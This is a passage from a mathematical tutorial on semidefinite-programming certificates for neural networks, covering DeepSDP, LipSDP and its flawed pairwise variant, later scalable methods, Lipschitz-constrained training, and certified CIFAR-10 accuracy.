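The limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ on a pixel $x_i$ again become a quadratic inequality, $(x_i-l_i)(u_i-x_i)\ge0$. Multiplying the limits of different pixels gives many more valid inequalities, but these did not tighten the bounds in the experiments. An $\ell_2$ limit needs only one inequality, $\varepsilon^2-\|x-\hat x\|_2^2\ge0$, where $\hat x$ is the original image.

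For the activation function, take any two inputs $a$ and $a'$, with outputs $z$ and $z'$. With the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, the output never moves in the opposite direction to the input and never moves further. The slope $(z'-z)/(a'-a)$ therefore lies between 0 and 1, which we can write as a quadratic constraint:

$$(z'-z)\big((a'-a)-(z'-z)\big)\ge0 .$$

This covers most common activation functions, but it also admits many functions that are rarely used in practice. If the range of a neuron's input is known, the constraint can be tighter. For inputs between −2 and 2, $\tanh(a)/a$ is never below 0.48.

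For the ReLU, Fazlyab and colleagues use the exact description from Raghunathan and colleagues' second relaxation, $z\ge0$, $z\ge a$ and $z(a-z)=0$. They add one constraint for every pair of neurons. All the neurons have the same activation function, so the inputs and outputs of neurons $i$ and $j$ are two points on the same curve, and the slope between these points also lies between 0 and 1:

$$(z_i-z_j)\big((a_i-a_j)-(z_i-z_j)\big)\ge0 .$$

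The two neurons can be in different layers. With 500 neurons there are about 125,000 such pairs.

### The S-procedure

The next step is to derive a bound on the network's output from these constraints. The S-procedure does this by adding them up. Suppose we want to show that a quadratic expression $q_0$ is never positive as long as $q_1,\dots,q_m$ are all non-negative. It is enough to find non-negative numbers $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$, called multipliers, for which

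$$q_0+\tau_1q_1+\dots+\tau_mq_m\le0$$

everywhere, whether or not the constraints hold. Where they do hold, the added terms are non-negative, so $q_0$ can't be positive. An equation such as $z(a-z)=0$ can have a multiplier of either sign, because the term it adds is zero.

One neuron, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, is enough to show this at work. To prove that $z\le1$, give the input constraint $1-x^2\ge0$ a multiplier of ½ and the ReLU equation $z(x-z)=0$ a multiplier of 1. Then

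$$(z-1)+\tfrac12(1-x^2)+z(x-z)=-\tfrac12(1-z)^2-\tfrac12(x-z)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is never positive. On the left, the second term is never negative for a permitted input and the third is zero, so $z-1$ can't be positive.

For a whole network, a computer has to find the multipliers. We collect the number 1, the inputs and all the neuron values in a vector $v$. Every constraint is then a quadratic form in $v$, and so is the weighted sum, $v^\top Mv$. The entries of $M$ depend linearly on the multipliers, so requiring that $v^\top Mv$ never be positive, written $M\preceq0$, is a linear matrix inequality (LMI).

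Suppose we want to prove that $c^\top f(x)\le d$ for every permitted input $x$, where $f$ is the network. The claim is true if the solver finds multipliers that satisfy the LMI, but it may also be true when no such multipliers exist. With a single constraint, under a mild condition, the multiplier exists whenever the claim is true, but this is not guaranteed with several constraints. The LMI remains linear if $d$ is also unknown, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest $d$ for which such multipliers exist. Fazlyab and colleagues call this program DeepSDP.

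Certifying an image with ten possible labels takes nine such proofs, one for each wrong class. The tutorial suggests replacing them with a single LMI. We fit an ellipsoid around the original scores, inside the region where the correct class wins, and then prove that the scores never leave the ellipsoid. This claim is stronger, so its proof can fail where the nine separate proofs succeed. The same method covers random noise. If an ellipsoid contains 95% of the noisy inputs, and the network provably gives a safe output for every input in it, then the output is safe with probability at least 95%.

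### Relation to the lifted relaxation

DeepSDP is close to the dual of the lifted relaxation. In the dual of Raghunathan and colleagues' program, each constraint on the matrix $P$ has a multiplier, and $P\succeq0$ becomes a matrix inequality in the multipliers, as in the three-variable example. The two programs therefore give the same bound under a mild condition if they use the same constraints.

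The published versions differ in their constraints. Raghunathan and colleagues limit the range of every hidden neuron except those in the last hidden layer. Fazlyab and colleagues use such ranges to find neurons that are always on or always off, then replace $z\ge a$ with $z=a$ for those always on and $z\ge0$ with $z=0$ for those always off. They also include the constraints on pairs of neurons. In the two-neuron network from the previous sections, the relaxed solution that gives $2.41\,\varepsilon$ already satisfies the pair constraint, so adding it doesn't bring the bound closer to the true $2\varepsilon$.

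This agrees with the experiments, in which constraints on pairs within one layer made no difference. Constraints on pairs from different layers tightened the bounds, especially in deep networks. Most pairs were redundant, but nobody had a way to predict which ones would help.

### Tightness and time

Fazlyab and colleagues compared four methods on random ReLU networks with ten inputs, one output and one to five hidden layers. They drew 100 networks for each depth and let each input change by up to 0.2. The table gives the average upper bound on the output and the average time in seconds. The lifted SDP is Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation, and the LP is Wong and Kolter's.

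| Hidden layers | LP | Lifted SDP | DeepSDP | Exact maximum | Time, lifted SDP | Time, DeepSDP | Time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7.62 | 2.74 | 2.52 | 2.04 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 26 |
| 3 | 50.60 | 12.21 | 11.08 | – | 31 | 34 | – |
| 4 | 368.65 | 54.15 | 47.74 | – | 95 | 79 | – |
| 5 | 3,004.9 | 266.3 | 218.8 | – | 208 | 165 | – |

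The two semidefinite bounds are almost the same with one hidden layer, but DeepSDP's is 18% lower with five. The LP takes negligible time, but its bound is nearly four times the true maximum with two hidden layers and about 14 times DeepSDP's bound with five.

DeepSDP itself is 5% above the exact value with one hidden layer and 24% above it with two. There are no exact values for deeper networks, so we can't tell how much of the growth from 2.52 to 218.8 is real. These networks are also untrained and have only ten inputs, so the comparison shows which relaxation is tighter on small problems but is weak evidence about certified error on images.

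### A network that steers a system

One of the experiments concerns a network in a feedback loop. The system has two state variables, which the controller should keep near zero, and develops according to

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}x_t+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}u_t .$$

Both state variables must stay between −5 and 5, and the control input $u_t$ between −1 and 1. Without control, almost any deviation from zero grows. Model predictive control, a standard method, chooses $u_t$ at each step by solving an optimisation problem over the next several steps, which takes time. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate it, using 6,284 sample states. The network has hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and its training does not guarantee that it will keep the state within the limits.

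They first had to make sure that the network respects the limit on $u$. Cutting an output $w$ off at −1 and 1 takes only two more ReLUs:

$$p=\mathrm{ReLU}(w+1),\qquad q=\mathrm{ReLU}(2-p),\qquad u=1-q .$$

For example, an output of 3 gives $p=4$, $q=0$ and $u=1$. The clipped controller is still a ReLU network, so DeepSDP applies to it without modification.

A set of states is invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. Proving this for one step is enough, because the next state is again in the set and the same proof applies. Fazlyab and colleagues used DeepSDP to bound the next state for every starting point in a square where both state variables lie between $-s$ and $s$. If the bounds lie within the square, the square is invariant. The largest square they could certify had $s=0.65$.

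The certified square is within 10% of the largest one in which any controller could keep the state, though it is small next to the limit of 5. At the corner where both variables equal $s$, the first variable becomes $2.4s+u$ in the next step, and $u$ can't be lower than −1. For the state to stay in the square, $2.4s-1$ must be at most $s$, so $s$ can't exceed 0.714. A set of a different shape might be larger.

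The tutorial also describes how to look for invariant ellipsoids by searching for a quadratic function $V(x)=x^\top Px$, with $P$ positive definite, that never increases from one step to the next. If $V$ never increases within some region around zero, every ellipsoid $V(x)\le c$ that fits inside that region is invariant. If $V$ shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, the state also converges to zero. The entries of $P$ can be unknowns in the same LMI as the multipliers.

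One can also bound the system's possible states after one step, then after two, and so on. This can prove that a vehicle reaches its goal without entering a forbidden area. But each bound is computed from the previous one, so the overestimates can accumulate.

### LipSDP

DeepSDP needs a new calculation for every image. A second paper from the same year, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019), introduced LipSDP, which uses the slope constraint to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound applies to all images at once. LipSDP compares two runs of the network on different inputs.

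Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two inputs and $\Delta z$ the resulting difference in the hidden neurons' outputs. The constants $b$ cancel, so the inputs to the neurons differ by $W_1\Delta x$. The slope constraint for neuron $i$ is

$$\Delta z_i\big((W_1\Delta x)_i-\Delta z_i\big)\ge0 .$$

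We want to prove that $\|W_2\Delta z\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2$, because $\sqrt\rho$ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Give each neuron's constraint a multiplier $2t_i\ge0$, and put the $t_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $T$. By the S-procedure, it is enough that

$$\|W_2\Delta z\|_2^2-\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2+2\,\Delta z^\top T\,(W_1\Delta x-\Delta z)\le0$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. As a matrix inequality, this is

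$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I&W_1^\top T\\ TW_1&W_2^\top W_2-2T\end{pmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

Both $\rho$ and $T$ enter linearly, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest $\rho$.

The function $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ had a product bound of 100.5, while its true constant is 14.1. Here $W_1$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and $W_2$ is the row $(1,10)$. The multipliers $t_1=2$ and $t_2=200$ satisfy the LMI with $\rho=200$, because

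$$\begin{aligned}200\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2-(\Delta z_1+10\,\Delta z_2)^2={}&4\,\Delta z_1(10\,\Delta x_1-\Delta z_1)+400\,\Delta z_2(\Delta x_2-\Delta z_2)\\&+2\,(10\,\Delta x_1-\Delta z_1)^2+200\,(\Delta x_2-\Delta z_2)^2+(\Delta z_1-10\,\Delta z_2)^2 .\end{aligned}$$

The slope constraints make the first two terms on the right non-negative, and the rest are squares. The output therefore changes by at most $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$ times the change in the input, and this factor is the network's true Lipschitz constant.

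LipSDP can also remove slack that rescaling the weights cannot. For $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the product of the weight norms is at least 2 however we rescale the neurons. With both multipliers equal to 1, the LMI holds for $\rho=1$, which again gives the true Lipschitz constant. The inputs of the two neurons always change in opposite directions, and the slope constraints prevent the outputs from changing in the same direction, so the output changes can't reinforce each other.

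LipSDP can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP gives 2. The slope constraints in LipSDP allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, although one of them is always off.

### The variant that coupled neurons

The original paper offers three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as in the derivation above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but looser. In the example with the constant of 14.1, it gives a bound of about 55.5. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons and was supposed to be the most accurate.

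Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this third variant is wrong. Their counterexample is a network with one input, one output and two hidden tanh neurons:

$$f(x)=\tanh(1-x)-\tanh(-x-1)-0.5 .$$

Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, the function is within 0.09 of the cosine, and its Lipschitz constant is about 1. A multiplier of 1 on the pair of neurons and 0 on each single neuron gives a matrix $T$ with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The input has the same weight in both neurons, so $TW_1=0$. Since $W_2^\top W_2$ equals $T$, the lower right block of the LMI is $-T$. The LMI then holds for every positive $\rho$, however small, which would prove that the function is constant.

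The mistake is in the constraint on pairs, which for differences between two runs would be

$$(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)\big((\Delta a_i-\Delta a_j)-(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)\big)\ge0 .$$

Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and that of another from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1. The first input has changed by 0.5 more than the second, yet the first output has changed by 1 less, so the left-hand side is $(-1)(0.5+1)=-1.5$. (In the paper's scaling this comes to −3. Pauli and colleagues print −2, which is also negative, so their conclusion stands.)

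The same kind of constraint is valid in DeepSDP because it compares two points on one curve during a single run. LipSDP compares changes, and how much a neuron's output changes depends on where its input started. Two neurons that start at different points therefore follow different curves, whereas the original proof assumed that they follow the same one.

Bounds from LipSDP-Network can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant, so they can't serve as certificates. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are unaffected because they use no pairs. Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem with a diagonal $T$, and later papers such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) use this corrected form.

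### What the LipSDP experiments measured

Fazlyab and colleagues tested the two valid variants on MNIST networks with five hidden layers and more than 97% accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than Scaman and Virmaux's heuristic SeqLip, and tighter bounds than CPLip, which requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers. The bounds were also close to what the paper calls the naive lower bound, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, and Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that LipSDP had almost found the true Lipschitz constants.

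This conclusion doesn't follow for ReLU networks. The naive lower bound is the Lipschitz constant the network would have if every activation function were the identity, and the real network's constant can be smaller. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the naive lower bound is 2 and the true constant is 1. The identity also satisfies the slope constraints, so LipSDP's bound can never be below the naive lower bound. A LipSDP bound close to this value is therefore nearly as tight as the constraints allow, but the true constant could still be lower.

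Networks trained against PGD attacks or on Wong and Kolter's linear-programming bound had lower Lipschitz bounds than networks with ordinary training. As Fazlyab and colleagues raised the perturbation limit used in training, both the Lipschitz bound and the accuracy fell. They also used the bounds to compute certified radii for MNIST digits in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. LipSDP works in the $\ell_2$ norm, so converting a radius to $\ell_\infty$ divides it by 28.

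The next table shows how the computing time grew on a nine-core processor, for networks with a single hidden layer.

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long on a network with six times as many neurons. LipSDP-Layer has far fewer multipliers but is only moderately faster, because the matrix in the LMI is just as large.

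The largest network in the paper had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes on it and LipSDP-Layer about 4. Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results, rather than solving one semidefinite program for the whole network. This is the 2013 product bound applied to five-layer pieces instead of single layers, so it can't account for any misalignment between one piece and the next.

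### Splitting the matrix instead of the network

With more than one hidden layer, LipSDP adds up the slope constraints of all the layers. Each slope constraint involves only a layer and the one before it, so the large matrix in the semidefinite constraint has non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and directly beside it. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used this pattern in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* to replace the semidefinite constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The two forms are equivalent because a matrix with this pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only two neighbouring layers.

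For a network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the original LMI has a matrix with 5,100 rows, while the split version has 50 matrices with 200 rows each. The solver still chooses all the multipliers together, so splitting the LMI, unlike splitting the network, doesn't loosen the bound. Xue and colleagues report that their method, Chordal-LipSDP, outperforms LipSDP, particularly as networks get deeper.

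Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, went further and chose the multipliers one layer at a time. Their method keeps track of how far the input must have moved to produce a given change in each layer. For the first layer, take a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_1$ of multipliers. The slope constraints ensure that $\Delta z_1^\top\Lambda_1(W_1\Delta x-\Delta z_1)$ is non-negative, where $\Delta z_1$ is now the change in the whole first layer. Subtracting this from $\|\Delta x\|_2^2$ and completing the square gives

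$$\|\Delta x\|_2^2\;\ge\;\Delta z_1^\top M_1\,\Delta z_1,\qquad M_1=\Lambda_1-\tfrac14\Lambda_1W_1W_1^\top\Lambda_1 .$$

The same step leads from each layer to the next:

$$M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\Lambda_iW_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\Lambda_i .$$

Every $M_i$ must be positive definite. The bound on the squared Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the squared change in the output to $\Delta z^\top M\,\Delta z$, where $z$ and $M$ are those of the last hidden layer. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes the matrices $M_i$ as measures of distance that telescope from the input to the last hidden layer.

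This recursion is equivalent to the large LMI if the multipliers are the same, so the only possible loss comes from how the method chooses them. ECLipsE finds each $\Lambda_i$ with a small semidefinite program that takes into account the next weight matrix but none of the later ones. The faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all the neurons in a layer the same multiplier and computes it with a formula, without looking ahead at all:

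$$\lambda_i=\frac{2}{\|W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\|} .$$

On the function with the true constant of 14.1, ECLipsE gives the exact answer because it takes the next layer into account and only one layer remains. Its multipliers are 0.02 and 2, so $M_1$ has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal. This means that a unit change in the input can change the first neuron by at most 10 and the second by at most 1, which are the true limits. ECLipsE-Fast uses 0.02 for both neurons, so the second diagonal entry of $M_1$ is only 0.0199. This allows the second neuron to change by up to 7. The output has a weight of 10 on that neuron, so the bound rises to 71.6, which is still lower than the product bound of 100.5.

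Xu and Sivaranjani report that their algorithms were up to several thousand times faster than existing methods on deep networks, with bounds that were very close or even better. ECLipsE's multipliers always satisfy the LipSDP-Neuron LMI, so its bounds can't be lower than the best LipSDP-Neuron bound. It can therefore only improve on bounds from versions that split the network, simplify the constraints or don't reach the optimum.

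The product of norms still takes much less computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as generally much less scalable than the product, despite progress from splitting the matrix and from faster optimisation algorithms.

### Lipschitz bounds in feedback loops

A Lipschitz bound can also help prove that a feedback loop containing a neural network is stable. The simplest test, called the small-gain condition, is whether the network's Lipschitz constant multiplied by the gain of the rest of the loop (how strongly it amplifies a signal) is below 1. If it is, disturbances can't keep growing as they go round the loop. The size of this test doesn't depend on the number of layers, but the test ignores the direction of the network's output.

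For example, take the system $x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t)$. If all we know about the ReLU is that its Lipschitz constant is 1, it could be adding to the state instead of subtracting from it, and a deviation could grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step. With the slope constraint we can do better. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two states and $\Delta z$ the difference between their ReLU outputs. One step later, the squared difference between the states is

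$$(0.5\,\Delta x-\Delta z)^2=0.25\,\Delta x^2-\Delta z(\Delta x-\Delta z)\le0.25\,\Delta x^2 .$$

Any two trajectories therefore get at least twice as close at every step.

Comparing two trajectories is useful when the network's layers have biases, because these can shift the system's equilibrium or leave it without one. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons for systems that also have uncertain parts, such as delays or motors with limited force. Its method is meant to keep some of the information that the small-gain condition discards without putting every neuron into one LMI.

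Wang and colleagues break up the full semidefinite condition and combine it with a fast Lipschitz estimate for the network. The LMIs for the feedback loop then depend only on the widths of the last two layers, however deep the network is, and include the small-gain condition as a special case. They then tighten the result by repeatedly updating the variables that link the network and the system. They report the best bounds so far for large networks on how strongly a disturbance affects the system's output. They also show by a counterexample that trajectories can converge towards one another without settling at a fixed point, so proving that the system comes to rest requires a further assumption that guarantees at least one convergent trajectory.

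## Training and building networks that satisfy a semidefinite condition

Fazlyab and colleagues' LipSDP uses semidefinite programming to bound the Lipschitz constant of a trained network. If the bound is 100 and a typical margin is 5, the certified radius is only 0.035. A tighter analysis may not help much, and a larger radius may require a different network. One can keep the LipSDP inequality satisfied as the weights change during training, or design the layers to satisfy it for any weights. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues used an eigenvalue penalty to discourage large bounds during training, whereas most of the methods below fix the bound in advance.

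### Constrained training with two copies of the weights

In the paper that corrected LipSDP, Pauli and colleagues also built a training method on it. Once the weights are unknowns too, the inequality is no longer linear, because it contains the products $W_2^\top W_2$ and $TW_1$. A standard rearrangement, the Schur complement, removes the first product by making the matrix larger. For one hidden layer and a Lipschitz limit $L$, the condition becomes

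$$M=\begin{pmatrix}L^2I&-W_1^\top T&0\\-TW_1&2T&-W_2^\top\\0&-W_2&I\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

To deal with the other product, they fix the multipliers $T$, for instance at the values LipSDP finds for a network trained in the ordinary way. The condition is then an LMI in the weights, but it excludes networks that satisfy the limit only with other multipliers.

They train with ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which keeps two copies of the weights. The copy $W$ fits the data and the copy $\bar W$ satisfies the LMI. Each round has three steps:

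1. Gradient descent changes $W$ to reduce the training loss plus a penalty for differing from $\bar W$.
2. A semidefinite solver looks for the $\bar W$ that satisfies the LMI and best matches $W$, corrected by the differences left over from earlier rounds.
3. The method adds the remaining difference to that running total, which pulls the copies together more strongly in the next round.

In a one-weight example, the network is $f(x)=wx$, the loss is $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$ and the limit is $L=1$. If $\bar w$ starts at 1 and the penalty constant is 1, the first three rounds give $w=2$, $1.5$ and $1.25$, while $\bar w$ stays at 1. Only $\bar w$ satisfies the limit in every round, so the guarantee applies to the network with the weights $\bar W$.

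Instead of fixing $L$, one can let the solver reduce it by adding a multiple of $L^2$ to the loss. Pauli and colleagues did this for a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons, using MNIST images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels.

| Training | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Penalty on squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
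| Penalty on the LipSDP bound | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

The LipSDP penalty reduced the bound by a factor of eleven and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A penalty on the weights gave a similar bound but lowered accuracy by six points. However, training with the LipSDP penalty took 45 times as long, even for this very small network. Pauli and colleagues tested the networks on images with random noise and did not report certified radii or accuracy under attack.

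### A barrier instead of a solver

Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, removed the solver from the training loop. They minimise

$$\mathrm{loss}-\rho\,\log\det M .$$

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. As the weights approach the edge of the permitted set, the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ goes to zero and the second term goes to infinity, so gradient descent moves the weights away from the edge. In the example with one weight, $\det M=1-w^2$. The minimum lies at $w\approx0.95$ for $\rho=0.1$ and at $w\approx0.995$ for $\rho=0.01$, so lowering $\rho$ during training lets the weights come closer to the edge.

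A step that is too long can cross the barrier, so after each step the program tries to write $M$ as a triangular matrix times its own transpose (a Cholesky factorisation). This is possible with an invertible triangular matrix exactly when $M$ is positive definite. The same factorisation supplies the gradient of the barrier. In a deeper network, the block pattern that Chordal-LipSDP exploits splits this work into a series of factorisations, each no larger than a single layer. The method can also train the multipliers along with the weights, since it no longer needs the condition to be linear. It needs a starting point inside the permitted set, which sufficiently small weights provide.

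On MNIST, with hidden layers of 100 and 30 neurons and a Lipschitz limit of 20, the barrier method took 1.74 times as long as ordinary training. The network reached 98.2% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 16.7, compared with 97.8% and 597 for ordinary training. ADMM took 104 times as long as ordinary training and reached only 88.3% accuracy. But the ADMM networks had a bound of 7.8, so the stricter limit may explain part of the difference in accuracy. On a toy problem with points in the plane, where both methods had a limit of 50, the barrier method reached 90% accuracy and ADMM reached 85%.

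Pauli and colleagues also used the barrier to train a Wasserstein GAN, in which one network generates images and a second scores how real they look. In theory, the second network must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Clipping the weights, an older way to enforce this, gave a bound of 0.005, far below the limit. A penalty on the gradient gave a bound above 1,200, which was too high to guarantee that the network met the limit. The barrier method gave a bound of 1.4, calculated in the same deliberately conservative way, and training took 2.4 times as long as with clipping.

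*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) is a more recent attempt to make such training scale. It changes variables so that the matrix condition is jointly convex in the transformed weights and the multipliers. The equation linking the transformed weights to the real ones is still not convex, and the solver's time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For larger networks, the paper splits the condition into one inequality per layer, $\tau_kI-W_k^\top W_k\succeq0$, and checks it on random low-dimensional subspaces. The smallest valid $\tau_k$ is the square of the layer's spectral norm, so the split returns to the product of norms from 2013 and loses the advantage LipSDP gets from treating the layers together.

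### A layer that never expands distances

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and an image with margin $m$ has a certified radius of $m/\sqrt2$. The difficulty is to build such layers without making them too weak to be useful. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, propose the layer

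$$h(x)=x-2\,WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x+b),\qquad T-W^\top W\succeq0 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, and $T$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. (The LipSDP multipliers correspond to the entries of $T^{-1}$ here.)

Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two inputs and $\Delta z$ the resulting difference between the outputs of $\sigma$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\|\Delta h\|_2^2&=\|\Delta x\|_2^2-4\,\Delta z^\top T^{-1}W^\top\Delta x+4\,\Delta z^\top T^{-1}W^\top W\,T^{-1}\Delta z\\&\le\|\Delta x\|_2^2-4\,\Delta z^\top T^{-1}\big(W^\top\Delta x-\Delta z\big)\\&\le\|\Delta x\|_2^2 .\end{aligned}$$

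The second line replaces $W^\top W$ with the larger matrix $T$. The third line uses the slope constraint, which makes $\Delta z_i\big((W^\top\Delta x)_i-\Delta z_i\big)$ nonnegative for every neuron $i$.

With one input, one neuron, $W=T=1$ and $b=0$, the layer is $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two terms gives a bound of 3, but the true constant is 1, because the second term changes the slope from 1 to $-1$ for $x>0$ and leaves it at 1 for $x<0$.

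A solver could find a suitable $T$ for given weights, but training would need a new $T$ at every step. Araujo and colleagues use a formula instead. Write $G=W^\top W$, choose any positive numbers $q_i$, and set

$$T_{ii}=\sum_j|G_{ij}|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}.$$

To see that $T-G$ is positive semidefinite, take any vector $u$ and apply the inequality

$$2\,|u_iu_j|\le\frac{q_j}{q_i}u_i^2+\frac{q_i}{q_j}u_j^2$$

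to every off-diagonal term of $u^\top Gu$. Adding up the results gives $u^\top Gu\le u^\top Tu$. When all the $q_i$ are equal, this is the familiar fact that a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row (diagonal dominance).

For example, if the columns of $W$ are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

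When the $q_i$ are equal, the diagonal entries of $T$ are 2 and 3. When $q_2/q_1=1.618$, both entries are 2.618, which is the squared spectral norm of $W$. A smaller entry of $T$ allows the corresponding neuron to contribute more to the output, so $q$ determines how the available steepness is shared among the neurons. Training adjusts the $q_i$ together with the weights.

Several earlier designs follow from the same condition on $T$. Setting every diagonal entry of $T$ to the squared spectral norm of $W$ gives the convex potential layer, which Meunier, Araujo and others derived from a differential equation in 2022. The linear map $WT^{-1/2}x+b$ also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and different choices of $T$ make it a layer with $W$ divided by its spectral norm, an orthogonal layer or the "almost-orthogonal" layer.

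### Sandwich layers

The sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester (2023) has no direct path from input to output. It places the activation between two matrices:

$$h(x)=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I ,$$

where $\Psi$ is diagonal with positive entries. The proof is again short. With $u=\Psi\Delta z$, the slope constraints give $\|u\|_2^2\le\sqrt2\,u^\top B\Delta x$, and therefore

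$$\|\Delta h\|_2^2=2\|u\|_2^2-2\|B^\top u\|_2^2\le\|\Delta x\|_2^2-\|\Delta x-\sqrt2\,B^\top u\|_2^2\le\|\Delta x\|_2^2 .$$

Unconstrained weights can produce suitable matrices $A$ and $B$ through the Cayley transform, which Luo and colleagues describe in their survey. For any square matrix $X$, let $K=X-X^\top$. Then

$$Q=\big(I+\tfrac12K\big)\big(I-\tfrac12K\big)^{-1}$$

is orthogonal. Taking as many rows of $Q$ as there are neurons and cutting them into a left part $A$ and a right part $B$ satisfies the condition. With one input, one output and two neurons, $Q$ is a rotation of the plane. A rotation by 45 degrees, with $\Psi=I$ and $b=0$, turns the layer into $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=|x|$.

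If we instead required both weight matrices to have norm 1, a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs could represent $\tfrac12|x|$ but no larger multiple of $|x|$, because the product of norms for $|x|$ is at least 2. The sandwich layer avoids this loss because its condition constrains both matrices together. This condition is the LipSDP inequality for one hidden layer with $L=1$ and multipliers $\Psi^2$. Every such network that LipSDP can certify with positive multipliers has this form, except that $AA^\top+BB^\top$ may be smaller than $I$. The matrices between two consecutive activations merge into one, so a stack of sandwich layers is an ordinary feedforward network. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* describes the construction as an unconstrained parameterisation of the networks that satisfy the semidefinite condition. The construction requires more computation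 than Araujo and colleagues' formula because the Cayley transform involves inverting a matrix.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Araujo and colleagues tested stacks of their SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly with a certificate at the stated $\ell_2$ radius, which is measured with pixel values from 0 to 1. The two SLL rows show the largest version, with 236 million parameters.

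| Layers | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, by Cayley transform | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | – |
| Convex potential | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | – |
| Almost-orthogonal | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| SLL, first published | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL, corrected | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by about two thirds of a brightness step. At radius 1, each value changes by 4.6 steps.

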